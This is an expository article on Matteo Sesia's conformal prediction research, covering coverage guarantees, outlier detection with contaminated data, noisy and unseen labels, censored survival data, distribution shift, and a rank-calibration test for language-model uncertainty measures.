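For numerical outcomes, the established adaptive method was conformalized quantile regression, which Romano and Candès had developed with Evan Patterson. It trains a model to estimate, for each case, the values below which the outcome will fall 5% and 95% of the time. These values form an interval, and the method uses calibration data to move both ends outward or inward until the intervals contain about 90% of the calibration outcomes. The interval's width can vary from case to case, but it is meant to leave out 5% of outcomes at each end.

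Leaving out the same probability at each end makes the interval longer than necessary when the outcome is skewed. Suppose waiting times average 10 minutes and follow an exponential distribution, in which short waits are the most common. The interval that leaves out 5% at each end runs from about 0.5 to 30 minutes. The interval from 0 to 23 minutes also contains 90% of waits and is about a fifth shorter.

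In *Conformal Prediction using Conditional Histograms* (2021), Sesia and Romano developed a method that finds the shorter interval automatically. It divides the range of the outcome into narrow bins and estimates each bin's probability for the case at hand. It then finds the shortest unbroken run of bins whose probabilities sum to at least a threshold. As in classification, the score of a calibration case is the lowest threshold at which the interval contains the true outcome.

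For this score to make sense, raising the threshold must never remove a value from the interval. Choosing the shortest run of bins at each threshold can break this rule. If the outcome's distribution has two peaks, the shortest 50% interval may sit on one peak and the shortest 60% interval on the other. The method starts from the shortest interval near the target level, then requires wider intervals to contain it and narrower ones to lie inside it.

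In a simulated example with a skewed outcome, histograms and conformalized quantile regression used the same neural network, and both covered 90% of cases. The average interval was 3.2 units long with histograms and 5.2 with conformalized quantile regression. Sesia and Romano designed this example to show the effect of skewness, so the gain would be smaller for symmetric outcomes. They also proved that, under technical assumptions, the histogram intervals approach the shortest possible ones as the data grow, provided the model's probabilities approach the true ones.

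They chose a single interval over a collection of separate ranges because it is easier to use. A doctor can act on a predicted blood pressure of 120 to 129, but would not know how to use five fragments of that range separated by tiny gaps. When the outcome's distribution has two peaks, however, a single interval may have to include the unlikely values between them.

### Is an average guarantee enough?

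The methods described so far guarantee only marginal coverage, which is the probability that a prediction set contains the true outcome, averaged over all cases. Suppose 90% of a hospital's patients belong to a group with 95% coverage, and the other 10% to a group with 45% coverage. The hospital's overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, so a 90% guarantee holds even though the smaller group's sets miss the true outcome 55% of the time.

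Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued that marginal guarantees are often not very useful for this reason. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, counts this among Recht's good points in *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* Someone making a decision about one patient wants conditional coverage, which means that the same probability holds for cases with that patient's features.

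Even with conditional coverage, a prediction set that contains a harmless rash and a melanoma does not indicate how likely each one is or how bad it would be to miss the melanoma. A doctor needs both to decide on a biopsy. Prediction sets are easier to use for routine screening, where a clinic can accept cases whose sets contain one label and send the rest to a specialist. But 90% marginal coverage does not guarantee 90% accuracy among the accepted cases, because the clinic has selected them by the size of their sets.

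No useful method can guarantee exact conditional coverage without further assumptions. If a feature such as blood pressure can take any value in a range, probably no calibration patient matches the new one exactly. Unless we assume that similar patients have similar outcomes, we can learn nothing about the new patient from the others. There are several proofs of this limit, including one by Candès and three co-authors. Lee and Ren (2025) explain in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* that any method with such a guarantee must produce trivial sets. For numerical outcomes, these are intervals of infinite average length.

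Researchers have therefore looked for guarantees between the two extremes. In *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023), Gibbs, Cherian and Candès developed prediction sets with weaker conditional guarantees that hold for samples of any size. Duchi's approach gives approximate coverage within groups of interest. In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024), Hullman criticises papers that overlook such work and treat all conformal prediction as the simple split version. But she warns that no method can overcome violated assumptions without knowledge of the problem.

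### Coverage for groups that the data single out

If a hospital knows which groups matter, it can calibrate separately within each one. This gives every group 90% coverage, though groups for which the model is less accurate will get larger sets. But five attributes with three values each define 243 groups, so 1,000 calibration patients leave only about four per group. At 90% coverage, a group with fewer than nine calibration patients has too few to set a usable threshold, so its sets must contain every label.

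*Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups* (Zhou and Sesia, 2024) describes a method that protects only the groups that seem to need it. For each new patient, the method looks for the attribute, such as sex or age group, that defines the group for which the model's prediction sets most often omit the correct label. It selects that attribute only if the error rate is significantly above the target.

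Choosing a group and calibrating on the same data would normally bias the result. The method avoids this by treating the new patient like everyone else. For each possible diagnosis, it adds the patient to the calibration data as if that diagnosis were correct. It then builds a set for every person in the enlarged data using only the others, and counts how often these sets miss in each group. One of the possible diagnoses must be correct, so one of these rounds uses exactly the data the hospital would have if it knew the patient's diagnosis.

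The method uses an attribute for the final guarantee only if it is selected under every trial diagnosis. The patient's prediction set combines the ordinary marginal set with the sets calibrated within the groups selected in the trials. The trials usually produce the same selection when the calibration sample is large, so the combined set is rarely much bigger than necessary.

Coverage is then at least 90% given the patient's value of the selected attribute. If the method selects sex and the patient is a woman, the guarantee applies to women for whom the method makes that selection. In a simulated example with six diagnoses, the data included few women and the model performed poorly for them. For two of these women, the marginal set missed the true diagnosis, while calibrating on every combination of attributes gave sets too large to be informative. The new method gave small sets that contained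 the true diagnosis.

The basic version of the method can miss a badly served group and protects at most one attribute, although an extension allows more. The method also works only with attributes recorded and listed in advance. Zhou and Sesia call it a compromise and say it cannot guarantee equal coverage for all sensitive groups.

In *Elements of Conformal Prediction for Statisticians*, an introductory overview, Sesia and Favaro (2026) stress that the guarantees are exact even for small samples. They also stress that most are marginal and need careful interpretation, a point on which Sesia and the critics largely agree. A 90% guarantee describes how a procedure performs over many cases, not the chance that it is right about one particular patient.

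### Ranking the uncertainty of language models

Prediction sets are harder to build for language models because a question can have countless differently worded answers. Researchers have instead proposed many numerical measures of a model's uncertainty. One is the negative log-likelihood, which is high when the model gives its own answer a low probability. Another, semantic entropy, is high when repeated answers to the same question differ in meaning. Some researchers ask the model how confident it is.

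These measures are hard to compare because they use different scales. *Uncertainty in Language Models* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which Sesia co-wrote, proposed a test called rank-calibration that uses only the order of the values. It checks whether more uncertain answers are worse on average. If an answer is among the 10% with the lowest uncertainty, the expected quality of answers at that uncertainty level should be among the top 10%. The rank-calibration error is the average gap between these two percentages, and it is zero for a perfect ranking.

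Huang and colleagues illustrated the problem with earlier tests by applying six measures to GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, on 11,322 trivia questions. They graded each answer from 0 to 1 by its overlap with a reference answer. The usual tests require a cut-off above which an answer counts as correct, and changing it changed which measure scored best. The negative log-likelihood appeared worst with a cut-off below 0.2 and best with one above 0.8. Rank-calibration, which requires no cut-off, rated the negative log-likelihood above eccentricity, a measure of how much a model's repeated answers differ.

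Rank-calibration gives no coverage guarantee, because it evaluates a ranking and does not measure how often answers are right. Suppose a model's most certain answers are right 40% of the time and its least certain ones 10% of the time, with a steady decline in between. The ranking is perfect, yet a user who trusted the most certain answers would be wrong 60% of the time. The overlap grades are also a weakness, because a correct answer in unusual words can score badly.

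GPT-3.5-turbo is now several generations old, so the 2024 results are little evidence of which measure works best for current models. Anyone with graded answers can repeat the test on any model. Coverage guarantees are available for narrower tasks in which the possible answers form a list. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026), for example, uses prediction sets to trace what caused an AI agent's error. The number of candidates varies from case to case, but the proof is essentially the same as the one for the 99 patients. It requires labelled past errors that are exchangeable with the new one.

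## What can his methods guarantee when the data are flawed or incomplete?

The guarantees of conformal inference require calibration data that are correctly labelled and exchangeable with the new case. Real data often fail this requirement, for example when frauds go unnoticed, hired workers mislabel photographs, or patients drop out of studies. In much of his work since 2021, Sesia studies how much such failures damage the guarantee and what assumption could replace the one that fails.

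### Outliers

An outlier is a case from a different distribution than the reference data, such as a fraudulent payment among normal ones. To test for outliers, a bank can train any model to score how unusual a payment looks, then score a separate reference set of *n* normal payments. The conformal p-value of a new payment is

(1 + number of reference scores at least as extreme as the new one) / (*n* + 1)

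If two of 99 reference payments score at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 3/100 = 0.03. A normal payment that is exchangeable with the reference payments has a 3% chance of ranking among the top three of 100 and so getting a p-value this low.

A bank that tests thousands of payments will want to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of normal payments among those it flags. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls this rate when the p-values are independent, but conformal p-values computed from the same reference set are dependent. If the reference set happens to contain few high scores, all the new payments get lower p-values.

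*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) showed that the correlation between the p-values of any two normal cases is 1/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of reference cases. This is only about 1% with 99 reference payments, but it adds up over many tests. For example, Fisher's test combines p-values to check whether a batch contains any outliers. With three new cases for every reference case, its false-alarm rate in large samples is 20.5% instead of the intended 5%.

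The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate because the p-values tend to rise and fall together. Bates and colleagues proved that the p-values have a form of positive dependence that, by an earlier theorem, is enough to guarantee this control. They proved that the guarantee also holds with Storey's correction, which estimates the share of normal cases in order to find more outliers. This was less expected, since positive dependence alone is not enough for Storey's correction.

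These results are exact for any sample size but, like marginal coverage, they are averages over possible reference sets. The paper therefore gives a way to raise the p-values so that there is a chosen probability, such as 90%, of drawing a reference set for which they are valid in all future tests. With 1,000 reference cases, one version of this adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

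Sesia and his coauthors compared the two kinds of p-value on a public data set of card payments, with a target false discovery rate of 20%. The ordinary p-values gave an average rate of 19.1% and found 68% of the frauds, but in the worst tenth of the data splits the rate was about 23% or higher. The adjusted p-values lowered that threshold to about 20% but found 61% of the frauds. Frauds made up 10% of each test set, compared with 0.17% of the full data, so they would be harder to find in practice.

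### Outliers hidden in the reference set

A bank can rarely be sure that its reference payments are all normal. Suppose five of the 99 are unnoticed frauds, and a new fraud scores lower than those five but higher than every normal payment. Its p-value is then 6/100 = 0.06. Without the five hidden frauds it would have been 1/95, or about 0.01, so they make the test too cautious.

In *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) proved that contamination does not push the false-alarm rate above its target whenever the outliers hidden in the reference data tend to score higher than normal cases. If they score lower, the test can raise too many false alarms, but the paper's formula implies that the excess is small. With 5% contamination and a target of 1%, the false-alarm rate cannot exceed about 1.05%, even if every hidden outlier has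 a low score. The main problem contamination causes is therefore missed outliers.

To clean contaminated reference data, Label-Trim has a person check the highest-scoring cases, for example the top 50, and removes only the confirmed outliers. Deleting all of these cases without checking would also remove normal ones and make new normal cases look unusual by comparison. The false-alarm guarantee becomes approximate, but the error shrinks as the number of normal reference cases grows. The proof also requires the number of checks to be at most the target rate times (*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of reference cases, so 50 checks at a 1% target require at least 4,999 reference cases.

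The table shows average results on six image data sets, with 5% contamination and a target false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Reference set | False-alarm rate | Outliers found, relative to no cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| Highest scores deleted without checking | 3.6% | 4.16 |
| Normal cases among 50 checked at random | 0% | 0 |
| Label-Trim, 50 checks | 0.8% | 1.79 |
| All outliers removed (impossible in practice) | 0.9% | 1.96 |

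Testing against the small clean set finds nothing because a p-value based on 50 cases cannot be lower than 1/51, or about 2%. Label-Trim uses the same number of checks but keeps the large reference set.

### Wrong labels

Companies often pay online workers to label large data sets, and the workers make mistakes. Prediction sets calibrated on their labels have the guaranteed coverage for the labels that workers would give, which are not always correct.

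In *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, Sesia, Wang and Tong (2023) worked out how label errors affect methods that set a separate threshold for each label. Suppose 95% of the photos labelled "cat" show cats and 5% show dogs. Standard calibration chooses a threshold at which "cat" is in the prediction set for 90% of these photos. If "cat" is also in the set for 10% of dogs at that threshold, the coverage *c* for real cats satisfies 0.95*c* + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.90, so *c* is about 94% and the sets are larger than necessary. This usually happens because a reasonable model rates the wrong labels as unlikely, and the threshold has to rise to include them. With a poor enough model, coverage can fall below the target.

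To correct the threshold, we need the coverage for real cats, but we can measure coverage only for photos labelled "cat" or "dog". Both groups are mixtures of real cats and real dogs, so if we know the proportions, we can solve for the coverage. Suppose 95% of the labels in each group are right, and at some lower threshold, "cat" is in the set for 85.9% of photos labelled "cat" and 12.1% of photos labelled "dog". Coverage for real cats is then (0.95 × 85.9% − 0.05 × 12.1%)/0.90 = 90%, so this threshold is right for a 90% target. With more than two labels, the same calculation uses the inverse of a matrix of proportions.

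The observed percentages are estimates, so the method adds a safety margin that shrinks as the calibration data grow. With this margin, coverage is at least 90% for every label, for any sample size and any classifier, if the proportions are right. The proof allows incorrect labels but assumes that labelling errors depend only on the true label. Blurry photos would probably violate this assumption, since people mislabel them more often.

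Sometimes the proportions are known exactly, as when an organisation scrambles some labels at random to protect privacy. Otherwise, one can estimate them from a small set of correctly labelled cases, by comparing a classifier's answers with the correct labels in that set and with the noisy labels elsewhere. The coverage guarantee still holds if the method allows for the uncertainty in these estimates. Treating the estimates as exact often gives smaller sets and worked well in experiments, but the guarantee no longer applies.

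In simulations with four classes and up to 15% wrong labels, the standard sets were too large and barely shrank as the calibration data grew. The corrected sets shrank and still covered at least 90% of cases. Sesia and colleagues also got valid coverage with smaller sets than the standard method's on CIFAR-10H, a collection of small photographs with imperfect labels.

Guaranteeing coverage for every label separately is hard because the safety margin depends on the label with the fewest calibration cases. In *Noise-Adaptive Conformal Classification with Marginal Coverage*, Bortolotti, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead aim for marginal coverage, a weaker guarantee that smaller prediction sets can achieve when data are limited. They tested their method on CIFAR-10H and BigEarthNet, a collection of satellite images.

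### Labels never seen before

In face recognition, the possible labels usually come from the labelled photos, so an ordinary prediction set cannot include a person who does not appear in those photos. If a third of new photos show such people, coverage cannot exceed 67%, whatever the target.

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, add a "joker" to the set, a symbol that stands for every label not yet seen. To decide when to leave it out, they test the hypothesis that the new case has a new label. If *M*₁ is the number of labels that appear exactly once among *n* labelled cases, the simplest p-value is

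(*M*₁ + 1) / (*n* + 1)

Suppose we have 999 labelled photos, and 49 people appear in only one photo each. If a new photo shows a new person, then 50 of the 1,000 photos show someone who appears only once. Under exchangeability, the new photo is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so its chance of being one of those 50 is 5%. The p-value is therefore 50/1,000 = 0.05. If we leave out the joker only when the p-value is at most 0.05, the probability that the person is new and the joker is missing is at most 5%.

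The formula closely resembles the Good–Turing estimator, which I. J. Good published in 1953 to estimate the probability that the next animal observed belongs to a new species. That estimate is *M*₁/*n*, or 49/999 here. The extra 1s make the p-value valid for samples of any size.

This simple p-value is the same for every new photo, so it cannot be used to distinguish a familiar face from a strange one. A better version scores how closely each photo resembles those of people who appear at least twice, and counts only the one-photo people whose score is at least as high as the new photo's. If there are nine, the p-value falls from 0.05 to 10/1,000 = 0.01, and it is safer to leave out the joker.

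A 10% error allowance must be split between mistakes about the joker and ordinary classification errors. The coverage guarantee is exact if the user fixes the split in advance and the data are exchangeable. Xie and colleagues instead use the data to choose the split, which works well in their experiments, but the proof does not cover it. Because the method adds up the separate error allowances, its prediction sets can be larger than necessary.

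They tested the method on photographs of 2,000 celebrities, using 2,000 to 6,000 labelled photos and a coverage target of 80%. It reached the target at every sample size, while standard sets fell short when there were few labelled photos. Reserving the rarest labels for training the classifier also made the sets smaller, since a model cannot learn to recognise someone whose only photo is in the calibration data. Because reserving these labels breaks exchangeability between the calibration data and new cases, the method reweights the calibration scores to compensate.

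### Patients who leave a study early

Suppose one patient in a cancer study dies after 14 months and another moves away after 20. We know the first patient's survival time, but we know only that the second lived more than 20 months. Counting 20 months as the second patient's survival time would make predictions too pessimistic. Leaving out everyone who moved away would also bias the predictions, because patients who live longer have more time to leave.

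Sesia and Svetnik's doubly robust method gives each new patient a lower bound on survival time, meant to be correct with a chosen probability. It builds on earlier conformal methods that require each patient's censoring time, which is when observation would have ended if the patient had not died. In right-censored data, this time is missing for every patient who died during the study. The new method fills it in with a time after the patient's death, drawn from a model of censoring times.

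The simplest version then keeps only patients with a censoring time beyond some cut-off, such as 24 months. For these patients, we know either the survival time or that it exceeds the cut-off. They are not typical of all patients, so the method weights them. If patients with certain features have a 25% chance of staying under observation for 24 months, each one who does counts four times. The weighted scores set the threshold for the lower bound.

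The guarantee is asymptotic, so coverage approaches the target as the data grow. It is also doubly robust, meaning that it holds if either the survival model or the censoring model is accurate. In both cases, it assumes that among patients with the same recorded features, leaving the study is unrelated to survival time. If patients leave because they are getting sicker in ways the data do not record, the guarantee can fail. In simulated and real data, the method was especially robust where the survival model was inaccurate.

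Their later paper on survival bands addresses screening. A band gives a range for a patient's estimated probability of surviving past each point in time. A clinic might flag patients as low-risk if their entire band at 12 months is above 50%. The method is designed so that, on average, at least half of the flagged patients survive past 12 months. A clinic can similarly flag patients as high-risk if their bands are below a chosen level.

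The method uses weights to account for censoring and controls the false discovery rate, where a false discovery is a flagged patient whose outcome contradicts the flag. This guarantee is also asymptotic. It applies to the flagged patients as a group, so it does not mean that each of them has at least a 50% chance of survival.

### Changing populations and the Capital One project

Sesia's Capital One project on credit risk and fraud detection helped fund the papers on contaminated reference sets and unseen labels. Both problems arise in fraud detection because some fraud goes unnoticed and a new kind of fraud may not have a label yet.

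Fraudsters also change tactics to avoid detection, so a model trained on old data becomes less reliable. A lender may have too few recent labelled cases to retrain a large model well. Sesia and his co-authors, two of whom work at Capital One, address this problem in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026).

Their method keeps the old model and uses some of the recent cases to train a second, simpler "audit" model, which predicts whether the old model's answer is right. If the old model classifies a payment as fraud and the audit model gives that answer a 70% chance of being right, the method assigns probabilities of 0.7 to fraud and 0.3 to a normal payment. It then calibrates prediction sets on the remaining recent cases. Marginal coverage is exact if new cases are exchangeable with those recent cases, however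 different the old training data were.

A second version is also designed to give 90% coverage among cases where the old model is unreliable. This guarantee is exact for groups defined by the audit model's scores, but only approximate for groups defined by the old model's true reliability. If 20% of cases are truly unreliable and the audit model misclassifies 2% of all cases, the paper's bound guarantees only 79% coverage in the unreliable group, though actual coverage may be higher.

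One experiment used tissue images that may show tumours. The old model was trained at one hospital, and 10% of the new images came from another. With 200 to 2,000 labelled new images, every method reached 90% coverage on average, but standard conformal sets fell below 90% on images where the old model was unreliable. The audited sets covered more of these images and were about as small as the standard sets on average. Retraining the old model led to larger sets that did not distinguish well between easy and hard images.

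The method depends on a good audit model, which is hard to train with very few recent cases, especially since some must be set aside for calibration. Zhou and colleagues leave for future work the problem of populations that change in real time. If fraudsters change tactics again after calibration, new payments are no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases, and the lender needs new labels.
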